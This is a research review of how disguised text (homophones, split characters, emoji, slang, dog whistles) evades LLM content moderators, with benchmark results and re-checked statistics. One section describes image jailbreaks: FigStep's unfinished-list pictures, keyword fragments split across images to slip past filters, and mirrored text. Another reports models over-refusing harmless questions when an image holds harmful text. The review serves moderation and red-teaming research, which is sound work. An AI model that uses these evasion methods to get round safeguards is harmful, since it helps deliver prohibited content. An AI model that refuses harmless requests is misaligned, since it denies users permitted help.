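A program can disguise Chinese posts by looking up homophones in a dictionary. In *ToxiCloakCN*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) took 4,582 posts from an existing dataset, half of them offensive, and had a program replace 30% of the characters with homophones. A higher share made the posts hard to understand. In a second version, the program replaced words with emoji. Where no emoji had the right meaning, it used one for a word that sounded similar.

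They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and three small open models, which they had trained on another set of Chinese posts. The scores are based on F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged posts that are really offensive, with recall, the share of offensive posts that the model flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The study used macro F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for detecting offensive posts and one for recognising harmless ones. Each score combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low.

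With instructions in Chinese, GPT-4o had a macro F1 of 0.796 on the original posts, 0.754 on the emoji version and 0.727 on the homophones. The three small models lost only 0.02 or 0.03 on homophones, while a simple list of offensive words fell from 0.300 to 0.003. That last figure looks wrong for macro F1, since a list that flagged nothing would score about 0.33 on a balanced set, though a large drop is expected because a word list would miss most homophones.

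GPT-4o sometimes reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. It labeled one disguised post offensive but misread it, so a score based on verdicts alone overstates how well it interprets posts. In another example, it didn't recognize a slang insult that the program had left undisguised.

### Disguises gathered from RedNote

Guo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Pronunciation*, argued that dictionary homophones are too simple and predictable to represent what people write. They built the PCR-ToxiCN dataset from comments on the Chinese social media platform RedNote (Xiaohongshu). PCR stands for "phonetic cloaking replacement", their term for disguising a word with something that sounds like it.

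They sorted these disguises into four types by what replaces the original characters. The last column gives the F1 score of Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, when it was asked for a verdict without reasoning.

| Replacement | Harmless example | Comments | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other Chinese characters | 李姐 (*Lǐ jiě*, "Miss Li") for 理解 (*lǐjiě*, "understand") | 352 | 0.574 |
| Latin letters | "eye" for 爱 (*ài*, "love") | 87 | 0.891 |
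| Digits | "88" (*baba*) for 拜拜 (*baibai*, "bye-bye") | 32 | 0.741 |
| A mixture | 1个鸡会 ("1 chicken meeting") for 一个机会 ("a chance") | 29 | 0.875 |

Replacement with other Chinese characters was both the most common type and the hardest to detect. One likely reason is that letters and digits stand out in a Chinese sentence, while a replacement character can produce a sentence that makes sense. One disguised insult in the dataset reads literally as "This building is sheltered from the wind".

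A comparison table in *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists PCR-ToxiCN as 12,000 items altered by rule, although the paper's text groups it with collected and human-written datasets. The table appears to be mistaken, since Guo and colleagues describe collecting real comments by hand, and their final set has 500. "Altered by rule" would fit ToxiCloakCN.

The comments were selected and edited, however. Guo and colleagues paraphrased the longer ones to protect the writers and avoid copyright problems. They searched for comments that fitted their four types, so any disguise outside those types would be missing. They also dropped comments that were unclear without context, and chose equal numbers of offensive and harmless ones. Like other collections of visible posts, this one excludes whatever the platform had already removed.

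The harmless half is useful because it also contains sound-alike spellings, mostly jokes and typing errors, so a moderator that flagged every odd spelling would do badly on it.

### An F1 of 0.672

OpenAI's o3-mini performed best on PCR-ToxiCN. It caught 136 of the 250 offensive comments and wrongly flagged 19 of the 250 harmless ones, for a precision of 136 ÷ 155 = 0.877, a recall of 136 ÷ 250 = 0.544, and an F1 of 0.672. If each disguised offensive comment is counted as an attack, 46% of the attacks succeeded.

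F1 can be misleading here. A moderator that flagged all 500 comments would be useless in practice, but its recall of 1 and precision of 0.5 would give it an F1 of 0.667. That is almost the same as the score of o3-mini, which correctly left 231 harmless comments alone.

The 0.672 and GPT-4o's 0.727 on ToxiCloakCN don't show that real disguises are harder than invented ones, because Guo and colleagues calculated F1 for the offensive comments only. GPT-4o scored 0.597 on their data by that measure, but its error counts give a macro F1 of 0.683, which is much closer to 0.727. The remaining gap could come from the disguises or from differences in the posts and platforms. The study has no scores for the same RedNote comments in plain spelling, so nobody knows how many of them GPT-4o would have missed without the disguises.

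The models also scored higher on near-homophones, which differ slightly in sound or tone, than on perfect ones, though Guo and colleagues had expected near-homophones to be harder to detect. Qwen2.5-72B's F1 was 0.710 on near-homophones and 0.485 on perfect ones. The researchers attribute the result to the small number of perfect homophones. The share of offensive comments, which was 57% for near-homophones and 30% for perfect ones, matters too, because F1 tends to be higher when more of the comments are offensive. Over the whole dataset, Qwen2.5-72B caught about 59% of offensive comments and wrongly flagged 15% of harmless ones. At those rates in both groups, its F1 would have been 0.69 for near-homophones and 0.61 for perfect ones, so the mix of comments accounts for a little over a third of the gap.

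### Does pinyin help?

A homophone keeps the sound of the original word, so a moderator might do better if it also received the post in pinyin. Xiao and colleagues reported that adding pinyin made all their models worse on disguised posts. Guo and colleagues reported that it recovered much of the lost accuracy on RedNote comments, and presented this as a correction of the earlier finding.

The scores conflict less. The table gives macro F1 when the instructions are in Chinese. The figures for collected comments are recalculated from error counts.

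| Disguises | Model | Text only | Text and pinyin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by rule | GPT-4o | 0.727 | 0.741 |
| Made by rule | Llama 3 8B | 0.666 | 0.638 |
| Made by rule | Qwen1.5 | 0.669 | 0.649 |
| Made by rule | Mistral 7B | 0.669 | 0.651 |
| Collected | GPT-4o | 0.683 | 0.717 |
| Collected | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.679 | 0.707 |

Pinyin slightly improved GPT-4o's score on Xiao and colleagues' own data, contrary to what they wrote. With English instructions, the score also rose, from 0.709 to 0.719. Only the small models got worse, and with English instructions they hardly changed. GPT-4o is the only model that both teams tested, and pinyin helped it on both kinds of disguise. The two conclusions therefore differ largely because the teams chose different models.

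The small models' training may explain why pinyin didn't help them. They learned the task from ordinary posts, where pinyin adds almost no information beyond the characters, so this training probably did little to teach them to use it.

The prompts also differed. Xiao and colleagues asked in one sentence for a judgment "based on pinyin". Guo and colleagues told the model to act as a comment moderator, defined offensive content, and asked it to combine the pinyin with the text. Their ordinary prompt included a warning that the text might contain homophones, but their pinyin prompt didn't, so the warning can't explain the improvement.

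GPT-4o gained 0.034 on the collected comments and 0.014 on those with invented spellings. The difference could come from the data, the prompt, or an update to GPT-4o between the two studies. A proper test would run both prompts on both datasets with the same version of the model. Even the larger gain is small, since GPT-4o caught 16 more offensive comments and wrongly flagged three more harmless ones.

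It is also unclear whether pinyin recovers "much" of the accuracy lost on the RedNote comments, because the study has no score for those comments in plain spelling. On the homophones generated by rule, GPT-4o's score fell by 0.069 and pinyin restored 0.014, about a fifth of the loss.

Pinyin also lowered GPT-4o's score on the original, undisguised posts, from 0.796 to 0.763. A dataset made up entirely of sound-alike spellings can't show this drop. On a platform where most posts are in plain language, adding pinyin to every post could do more harm than good.

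Asking models to reason step by step before answering made them miss more disguised insults. GPT-4o's F1 for offensive comments fell from 0.597 to 0.533. GPT-4o took the sentence about the sheltered building literally, found no insult and concluded that it contained no homophones. Some models also flagged fewer harmless comments when they reasoned, so part of the effect was that they became more reluctant to call anything offensive.

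### Familiar homophones and new ones

A model can recognise a homophone by working out the sound or by remembering what the phrase means. "Banana-green" (蕉绿, *jiāolǜ*) is a common joke spelling of "anxiety" (焦虑, *jiāolǜ*), and a model has probably seen it many times in training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested how much models depend on remembered meanings.

One study collected 365 well-known homophones from Weibo and Tieba, a Chinese discussion forum, and asked four models to restore the original words. A program then made four new variants of each homophone. Two used different characters with the same pronunciation, and the other two also changed the tone. For "banana-green", one variant was 浇律, a meaningless pair of characters pronounced exactly the same way.

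| Model | Well-known homophones | New, all characters replaced, same pronunciation | Average of all new variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.2% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.6% | 6.0% | 6.5% |
| o3-mini | 62.2% | 33.7% | 37.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.3% | 51.5% | 51.4% |

The invented spellings that are pronounced the same as the collected ones best test whether a model relies on sound or memory. A model that used only sound would do equally well on both, but DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 32 points lower on the invented ones. It still restored about half of them, so it wasn't relying on memory alone. The smallest models restored few homophones of any kind.

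Some of the new variants may be unfair tests, because people might not be able to restore them either, especially without a surrounding sentence. Participants in the Weibo experiment could name all the hidden keywords only 30% of the time, even when they read whole posts. When Ma and colleagues put the well-known homophones into sentences, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 83.3% to 89.6% and o3-mini's from 62.2% to 72.3%.

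Adding pinyin to those sentences made no difference to either of the larger models and made the two smaller ones worse. Since these homophones were collected, this is further evidence that the source of the disguises doesn't determine whether pinyin helps, although restoring a word is a different task from judging whether a comment is offensive. Worked examples that explained the link in sound did help, raising o3-mini to 76.2%.

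Because a language model had written the test sentences, the researchers also tried ten of the homophones in 100 real Weibo sentences. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did about as well as on the synthetic sentences, but Qwen2.5 7B fell from 80% to 64% and Llama 3.1 8B from 30% to 12%. The synthetic figures appear to come from only ten sentences, so they are rough, but the drops suggest that synthetic sentences can make a weak model look better than it is.

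### Old disguises make an easy test

If a model has memorised the common disguises, a test built from them will overestimate how well it handles new ones, as it would for a keyword filter that blocks "May 35th". The size of the overestimate depends on the collection. Ma and colleagues deliberately chose frequent homophones, whereas many of the RedNote comments probably contain wordplay made up on the spot. Later models may also train on public datasets and memorise the disguises in them.

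*"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that models often rely on memorised patterns when they interpret sound-alike spellings. Training a moderation model on collected examples may just add to what it has memorised. *Breaking the Cloak!* (2025) tested detectors on ToxiCloakCN and found that fine-tuned models learned only the fixed pairs of disguised and original terms in their training data.

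*Breaking the Cloak!* proposes a method that uses a list of toxic words and a map of characters that sound alike to find every possible match in a post. It can recognise a homophone that nobody has used before, so for this tactic a rule can cover cases that a collection lacks. However, the method will miss a newly invented insult until someone adds it to the list.

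## Split characters and text in images

A list of characters that sound alike doesn't help detect split characters, because the halves rarely sound like the whole. For example, 强 is pronounced *qiáng*, but 弓虽 would be *gōng suī*. *SinoGlyphBench* measured how well LLM moderators cope with such visual disguises. Its disguises are synthetic, but every disguised post comes with an unaltered version, which the RedNote comments in PCR-ToxiCN lacked.

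### Two ways to disguise 加

Splitting turns 加 (*jiā*, "add") into its two parts, 力 ("strength") and 口 ("mouth"). Look-alike substitution also replaces the parts with symbols from another script, as in カロ, which looks much like 加 but consists of the Japanese characters for *ka* and *ro*.

The researchers took 980 Chinese posts from three datasets, including PCR-ToxiCN, and gave each post one of four labels: hostile to a social group, otherwise abusive, harmless, or too unclear to judge. They also marked the words that decide the label, such as an insult. A program then altered only those words, only the words around them, or both. The models received each version as typed text, and those that accept images also received it as a picture of black text on a white background.

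Each comparison holds the post, model, prompt and format constant, so differences between datasets can't explain the results. The researchers also selected 157 posts with equal numbers of alterable characters inside and outside the marked words, because otherwise the program might have disguised one part more heavily than the other.

Two annotators looked at 572 altered characters out of context and identified the original 99.13% of the time. However, the researchers had already discarded substitutions they found illegible, and judging by the published percentages, only about 30 of the 572 were look-alikes.

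Split characters may be harder to read in whole posts than on their own. In *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) used a program to disguise toxic posts in eight ways and asked four people to rate the disguised posts for readability from 1 to 5. Posts with split characters averaged 3.5, while posts with traditional characters in place of simplified ones averaged 4.5.

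### A modest average hides many changed verdicts

*SinoGlyphBench* ran 12 models through 176,916 paired evaluations, each comparing a model's verdicts on the original and altered versions of a post. On the altered versions, the models missed harmful posts 6.1 percentage points more often and wrongly flagged other posts 4.7 points more often. Of the verdicts that were correct on the original posts, 75.7% stayed correct.

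A quarter of the correct verdicts, or about 12% of all verdicts, became wrong. Accuracy fell by only 5 points, from about 50% to 45%, because about 7% of all verdicts went from wrong to right.

| Characters altered | Fall in accuracy | Correct verdicts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Only the deciding words | 4.4 points | 77.3% |
| Only the other words | 2.1 points | 81.6% |
| Both | 8.5 points | 68.3% |

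Models changed many verdicts even when the words that decided them were intact, so odd-looking text seems to affect their judgments in general. Some borderline verdicts might also change if a model judged the same post twice.

The averages are a poor guide to what a determined evader could achieve, because a third of the evaluations altered only the words that don't decide the label. Someone trying to hide an insult would have little reason to do that. When the program altered everything it could, missed harm rose by 12.5 points.

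Some of the source posts were also already disguised. PCR-ToxiCN consists of comments with sound-alike spellings, and Yang and colleagues' dataset contains machine-disguised posts. For such posts, the benchmark measures the effect of adding a visual disguise to an existing one. This could make the effect look too small, since the model may have already missed some posts without the visual disguise, or too large, if two disguises together are much harder to read than one.

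The labels are another source of uncertainty. Before discussion, the two annotators' agreement was 0.333 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the models' apparent errors are therefore judgments that people also disagreed on.

### Some models barely noticed

The average also combines very different models. This table shows what share of their correct verdicts five of the models kept on the 157 balanced posts when the program altered both the deciding words and the rest of the text.

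| Model | Split, typed | Look-alikes, typed | Split, image | Look-alikes, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 98.1% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 88.2% | 76.9% | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.0% | 66.7% | 71.2% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.2% | 48.0% | 52.0% | 58.2% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 51.9% | 43.3% | 57.6% | 52.5% |

Putting the text in an image helped models with look-alike characters but hurt them with split characters. Across all three kinds of alteration, the ten models that accept images kept 76.1% of correct verdicts when look-alikes were typed and 80.7% when they were in images. For split characters, the share fell from 82.6% to 78.1%. Images probably help with look-alikes because they preserve the resemblance between カロ and 加, which character codes don't capture. But the model also has to recognise every character in the image, which can introduce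 mistakes it wouldn't make with typed text.

Warning the models that the text might contain disguises helped only slightly, raising the overall share of correct verdicts they kept by 1.0 to 1.5 points, depending on the disguise and format. On fully altered posts with typed look-alikes, GPT-5.5 rose from 66.7% to 76.8%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62.8% to 58.1%.

### Reading, recovering and judging

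To find where errors arose, the researchers had each model transcribe the visible text, restore the intended message and then choose a label. The first step to go wrong was the transcription in 24.8% of cases, the restored message in 12.0% and the label in 32.8%. The other 30.4% of answers were right at every step. These shares depend on how closely a transcription has to match, and transcription errors ranged from 16.7% under looser rules to 33.8% under stricter ones.

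The models chose the right label about 45% of the time, so roughly a third of their correct labels followed a faulty transcription or restoration. The disguise probably contributed little to many of the labelling errors, because the models also mislabelled about half of the originals.

Fine-tuning can make a model flag more disguised posts without improving its ability to interpret them. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on only ten disguised examples. Its detection rate on two kinds of disguise rose from under 60% to over 98%, but the share of normal posts it wrongly flagged also rose, from 2% to more than 30%. Native speakers who checked its answers found that it still couldn't interpret the disguised text. A red teamer who counted only missed posts would have judged the training successful.

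### A request inside a picture

Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) found in *FigStep* that early models often followed harmful requests written in a picture. They rewrote each request as the title of an unfinished list, turned the list into a picture, and sent it with a neutral message asking the model to complete the list.

All the data is synthetic. GPT-4 wrote the 500 requests, 50 for each of ten topics drawn from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta, and a script produced the pictures. The researchers tried each request five times and counted a success if people judged that any of the answers broke the policies.

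Across six open models, the average success rate was 44.8% for typed questions and 82.5% for pictures. The gain varied widely, from less than two points for one version of MiniGPT-4, which already answered 83.4% of the typed questions, to nearly 79 points for CogVLM, which went from 8.2% to 87.0%. CogVLM's 8.2% is misleading, because the model often failed to understand typed questions and replied that the image contained no such information.

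A smaller experiment with 50 requests separated the effect of the picture from that of the list.

| What the model received | LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed question | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| Question in a picture, with a typed request to answer it | 0% | 26% | 4% |
| Typed list to complete | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| List in a picture, with a typed request to complete it | 92% | 90% | 82% |

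Putting the question in an image had little effect by itself. The attack also needed the unfinished list, which the researchers devised. People who post photographs of handwritten notes have no reason to come up with such a list, since their readers don't need persuading to respond. Testing these models with only such photographs would have made them look fairly safe.

Simple defences did not work well. Text-recognition software detected the words in 89% of the pictures, but when Gong and colleagues passed the extracted text to two classifiers, one flagged 40% of it as harmful and the other 30%. Telling the model to check pictures for harmful instructions cut the attack's success rate from 82% to 64% on CogVLM and from 90% to 80% on MiniGPT-4, and made no difference on LLaVA.

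The attack succeeded less often against OpenAI's models. It worked on 34% of requests to GPT-4V and 48% to GPT-4o, compared with 18% and 28% for typed questions. OpenAI had said that it checked images for harmful text, so the researchers split the key words into fragments and put each fragment in a separate image. This raised the success rates to 70% for GPT-4V and 62% for GPT-4o. Like character splitting, this method depends on the model reassembling pieces that the filter checks one at a time.

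### What later models do with text in pictures

By 2026 the original attack had stopped working on some models. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) tried several published image attacks, all synthetic, on 313 harmful requests, with one try per request. Another program scored the answers. The table gives the success rates for three of the attacks.

| Model | Unfinished list (*FigStep*) | Mirrored text | Mosaic of pictures |
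|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 81% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 2% | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13% | 90% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 29% | 96% | 60% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 73% | 78% | 84% |

Fewer tries alone can't explain GPT-4o's fall from 48% to zero, since none of the 313 requests succeeded. Updates to the model may explain much of it. The judge and the questions also differed. The earlier questions included requests for professional advice, which models tend to answer more readily than requests for help with a crime.

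GPT-4o resisted the unfinished list but not mirrored text. Weibo users also flip images to evade censors, but the research attack adds a hint that tells the model how to decode the picture, which a person posting for other people would leave out. None of the five models is a current flagship, so the results are weak evidence of how the newest ones would respond.

One explanation for the improvement is that models now apply their refusal training to words they read in an image. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models with a neutral request to list the steps of whatever the image showed. The models refused 62% to 100% of the time when the image contained harmful text, and 10% to 93% of the time when it was a harmful picture without text. Every model refused less often for the pictures than for the text. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking had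 the lowest refusal rate for harmful text, which fits its poor result in the table above.

The same tendency leads to over-refusal. When the image contained harmful text, the models refused 11% to 60% of harmless typed questions that were unrelated to the image. Someone who uploads a screenshot of a threatening message and asks an innocent question could be refused.

*MMAligner* (2026) reports a less reassuring result. Across four open models, refusals of unsafe requests fell by an average of 31.61% when the request included an image. The refusal rates of two older LLaVA models dropped below 5%, but Qwen2.5-VL's rate also fell, from about 80% to below 50%. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that a version of Qwen2.5-VL refused 79% of harmful texts in images. The two studies used different prompts, and *FigStep* showed that the wording around an image can matter a lot.

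In *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of models in several languages, attacks succeeded 47.18% of the time when typed text stated the harmful request and 35.49% when it appeared only as text in an image. This is evidence against treating images as a reliable way around refusal training, but it doesn't prove that images make attacks weaker, because the requests in the two groups weren't matched.

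A low attack success rate can also mean that the model couldn't read the text in the image. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that PALO, an open multilingual model, gave unsafe answers mostly when the text in the image was in English, and almost none when it was in Bengali, Hindi or Urdu. A model that learned to read those scripts better might become less safe unless its refusals improved too.

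### Disguises made by sellers

*EVADE-Bench* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,833 texts and 13,961 images from Chinese e-commerce platforms, where sellers disguise claims that advertising law forbids. The products include slimming aids, health supplements and treatments that supposedly make people taller. Sellers split or misspell words, hint at a claim without making it, and crop or distort pictures. Experts labelled the examples using rules based on the law.

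The researchers started with 25,380 texts and 48,000 images. After removing duplicates and sampling for variety, they ran the remaining items through models of different sizes and kept only the items on which the models disagreed. This removed easy cases, but it would also have removed any disguise that fooled every model in the same way. The remaining disguises are authentic, but their frequency and difficulty no longer match what sellers post.

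The researchers then scored 26 models on partial accuracy, which requires at least one correct category for an item, and full accuracy, which requires exactly the right set. On images, Claude 3.7 had the highest partial accuracy of the models, at 58.8%, and GPT-4o had the highest full accuracy, at 27.0%. Human experts scored 69.2% and 51.4%.

Those scores do not show that the disguises defeated the models. Many of the categories overlapped. An advertisement for a slimming product, for example, may also make a health claim. Merging the overlapping rules more than doubled GPT-4o's full accuracy on the same images, to 58.1%. In 79 of the 100 errors the researchers examined, GPT-4o had spotted the relevant content but failed to find the right rule or misunderstood it. Only 13 involved missing or altered information, and 4 involved text too distorted or obscured to recognise.

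Like PCR-ToxiCN, *EVADE-Bench* has no undisguised versions of its examples, so unlike *SinoGlyphBench*, it can't isolate the effect of a disguise. But it contains combinations of wording, layout and cropping that a catalogue of split characters would omit.

The researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 80% of the collected images and tested it on the rest. In their sample of 100 errors, the number fell to 17 after fine-tuning. That is a large improvement, but the training and test images came from the same collection, and sellers copy one another's advertisements. A test on advertisements from a later year or another platform would better show how well the training generalises.

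Companies can also combine the two kinds of data. In *Xuanwu*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small moderation model for Hello Group, a Chinese social networking company, on data that included synthetic spam and examples labelled by people. The model caught 82.8% of rule-breaking text in images designed to be hard to read, compared with 76.7% for Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini had not been trained on the company's material, so the gap reflects the smaller model's familiarity with Hello Group's rules and spam as well as its skill at reading distorted text. The comparison doesn't show how much the synthetic examples contributed, because it includes no version trained on only one kind of data.

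## Slang and coded words

Unlike split characters, slang terms such as "Big White" have no rule for recovering the original wording, so a reader must already know the code or infer it from the rest of the message.

*Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) measured how well GPT-5.4 spotted different kinds of coded language in 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky. The model spotted 80% of the posts with altered spellings, 65% of those with sound-alikes, 59% of those in ciphers with a fixed rule, and 56% of those in which an ordinary word or phrase had a new agreed meaning. When the prompt described 11 ways of encoding meaning, detection rose to 94% for altered spellings, 95% for ciphers and 71% for new meanings. New meanings are harder to explain in a prompt than a cipher's rule because the prompt can't list what every community means by every word.

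### "Newspaper eat"

Some Chinese-speaking customers hide complaints in Google Maps reviews so that other Chinese speakers can read them but the business can't. One reviewer wrote "Newspaper eat", a character-by-character translation of 报吃 (*bào chī*), which sounds like 不好吃 (*bù hǎo chī*, "not tasty") when spoken quickly.

*"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* introduced CodedLang, a benchmark built from such reviews. The researchers started with 23 examples from news reports and social media and searched for the same codes in reviews of US businesses written up to 2022. They added each new code to the search, along with homophones that Ma and colleagues had gathered from Weibo and Tieba, until they found no new ones. Of the 7,744 reviews they labelled, 900 were coded. They sorted the codes into seven classes, and a review could belong to more than one.

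| Class | Example | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Homophone that is a real phrase | 炒鸡 (*chǎo jī*, "fried chicken") for 超级 (*chāojí*, "super") | 333 |
| Homophone that is not a real phrase | 灰常 (*huīcháng*) for 非常 (*fēicháng*, "very") | 292 |
| Letters or phonetic symbols | "rmb" for 人民币 (*rénmínbì*, "Chinese yuan") | 200 |
| Emoji | Emoji for "spicy chicken" (*là jī*) in place of 垃圾 (*lājī*, "rubbish") | 48 |
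| Cipher | A string of apparently random letters | 47 |
| Look-alike | 口乞 for 吃 ("eat") | 34 |
| Sound borrowed across languages | 古德 (*gǔdé*) for the English word "good" | 7 |

Most of the examples in CodedLang are respellings, because it leaves out jargon and dialect unless the writer also disguised them. It is therefore weak evidence about pure slang. "Newspaper eat" falls between respelling and slang, since each step follows a rule but the reader has to guess which rules the writer used.

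The models had to decide whether a review was coded, name the class, and predict the star rating. The table shows the results for the first and third tasks. The rating error is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual number of stars, so lower is better. For the last column, the researchers replaced each code with its meaning.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Rating error, coded | Rating error, decoded |
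|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 1.90 | 1.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 1.30 | 0.89 |

Decoding the reviews helped GPT-5 mini and the two small models, so part of their error came from not understanding the codes. Decoding made almost no difference to the other two models. Naming the class was harder than spotting a code, and DeepSeek-V3.2's F1 ranged from 0.40 to 0.74 depending on the class.

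The detection scores would be worse on a real platform, where coded reviews are rare. When the researchers read 5,391 restaurant reviews, they found 19 coded ones, or 0.35%. If DeepSeek-V3.2's score covers the whole dataset, the model wrongly flagged about 3% of the uncoded reviews. At those rates, about one in 12 of its flags on ordinary restaurant reviews would be correct. The share might be higher, because the search picked many of the dataset's uncoded reviews for their resemblance to coded ones.

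Newer models still make many mistakes. Firoozfar and colleagues tested three on 800 CodedLang reviews, about half of them coded. With a basic prompt, GPT-5.4 was right 58% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 72% of the time. Adding descriptions of the 11 ways of encoding meaning to the prompt raised accuracy to 70% and 81%, even though the researchers had developed the descriptions for English posts.

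CodedLang treats coded writing as a way of communicating, used by people who may face retaliation for a bad review, and objects to treating it only as an attack. The most common code in its data, 滴 (*dī*, "drip") for the particle 的 (*de*), often just makes a sentence sound cute. An LLM moderator that penalised all coded writing would remove jokes and honest warnings to other diners.

### Dog whistles

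A dog whistle is a phrase that seems innocent to most people but has a second meaning for insiders. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "soy", which usually refers to a bean product but can also mock a man as liberal and effeminate. The word is spelled normally, so a moderator can't uncover the second meaning by correcting the spelling and has to decide which sense the writer intended.

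One study tested models on 100 sentences from Reddit and the US Congress, half of which contained a dog whistle. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4 correctly judged whether a dog whistle was present 85% of the time, but identified the phrase only 60% of the time and its meaning 55%. Online workers, who chose phrases and meanings from a list, scored 67%, 49% and 47%. Outperforming these workers is weak evidence of skill, since dog whistles are meant to go unnoticed by the general public.

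GPT-4 did much better when the prompt supplied the phrase and its hidden meaning. In a separate test, about 96% of the sentences it marked as coded were coded, but the researchers kept only answers that stayed the same over repeated runs, so they missed more coded sentences. They used this method to collect 16,550 examples, and 85% of the 400 they checked by hand were correct.

### Inferring the meaning from context

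Giving a model the meaning of a coded term works only if somebody already knows it. In *IYKYK* (de Kock, Riabi and colleagues, 2026), experts checked how well Llama 3.3 could define terms from two extremist forums, Incels and Stormfront. For Incels terms, 44.7% of its definitions were correct when the prompt gave little more than the term, and 90.3% were correct when the prompt included ten posts containing it. The longer prompt also named the forum and explained the task, so the posts may not account for the whole improvement.

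On Stormfront, ten example posts raised the figure to only 73.5%. The researchers suspect that acronyms are the cause, because context rarely reveals what the letters stand for. Llama gave "KLASP" the plausible expansion "Keep Loyalty And Safety Paramount", but it stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle". Example posts can also mislead. The forum uses "apache" in a transphobic joke, but all ten posts for that term happened to be about real helicopters.

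People who don't belong to a community also struggle with its slang. In *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication*, Okatsu, Takada and colleagues (2026) had three graduate students and two open OpenAI models try to explain 100 hard messages picked from cybercrime chats on Discord, a messaging platform.

| Reader | What they could use | Correct, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
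| Students (average) | The message alone | 2.7 |
| Students (average) | 20 messages before and after | 5.3 |
| Students (average) | Full chat history, web searches, dictionaries and a language model | 62.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | The message alone | 37 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20 messages before and after | 58 |

The 62.7 figure is inflated because the same students had agreed on the reference answers. They also had help from a language model, which may have made those answers more like the models' own. Still, the gap is large given that both had the same 41 messages to read. The larger model's training data probably included many of the terms, since the model came out about two years after the chats. It sometimes interpreted spellings such as "m3th0d" correctly, but it took "djs", short for the department store David Jones, to mean discounts.

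These results support keeping the surrounding conversation when collecting slang. A test that presents each message alone underestimates how well a moderator would do on a platform where it can read the thread. On the other hand, PCR-ToxiCN dropped comments that were unclear without context, which probably removed some of the hardest slang.

### The point where readers lose the meaning

The more words a writer disguises, the fewer readers can follow. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, call the point at which most readers lose the meaning the "Majority Understandable Modulation", where modulation means the amount of disguise. If *d* is that amount, they model the share of readers who understand as

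*U*(*d*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*α*(*d* − *β*))).

Here *β* is the amount of disguised wording at which half the readers understand, and *α* sets how steeply understanding falls around that point. A group that shares more background knowledge has a higher *β*, so its members can disguise more words and still understand one another.

To estimate these limits, the researchers wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation. They produced 700 texts by disguising one to five words in each sentence in seven ways, starting with the words that most affected GPT-4o's verdict. Seven models then judged whether each text was misinformation and, in a separate test, tried to restore the original words. The table shows how many words the researchers could disguise before a model's success rate fell below half.

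| Disguise | GPT-4o: restores words | GPT-4o: detects misinformation | Claude Sonnet 4.5: restores words | Claude Sonnet 4.5: detects misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code words | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Paraphrase | 0.8 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| Emoji | 2.4 | 3.3 | 2.7 | Over 5 |
| Respelling that makes another word | Over 5 | 3.7 | Over 5 | 3.3 |
| Sound-alike spelling | Over 5 | Over 5 | Over 5 | Over 5 |

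Code words became unintelligible before they evaded detection. All seven models lost the meaning after 0.5 to 1.2 substitutions but failed to detect the misinformation only after 1.7 to 2.7, or 3.7 using the higher of two conflicting figures for GPT-4o mini. The models could read sound-alike spellings but still recognised the misinformation. For these two models, respelling a word as another word was the only disguise in the table that evaded detection while remaining readable. It resembles the homophones that form real phrases, the most common class in CodedLang.

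These thresholds are rough because some of the curves fitted the data poorly and no people took part. The test of understanding was also strict, requiring a 95% match with the original words. In the Weibo experiment, readers usually reported no difficulty with a post even when they couldn't name every hidden keyword. No community had learned the researchers' code words, whereas real code words spread because people learn them. The thresholds therefore probably underestimate how much slang a group can use among itself, though they may be a fair guide to slang that strangers have to guess.

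### Attacks that no person could read

A program that searches only for text a moderator will miss may produce text that readers can't understand either. Under a simple attack success rate, this text counts as a failure of the safeguard, even though a post that nobody understands can't spread misinformation.

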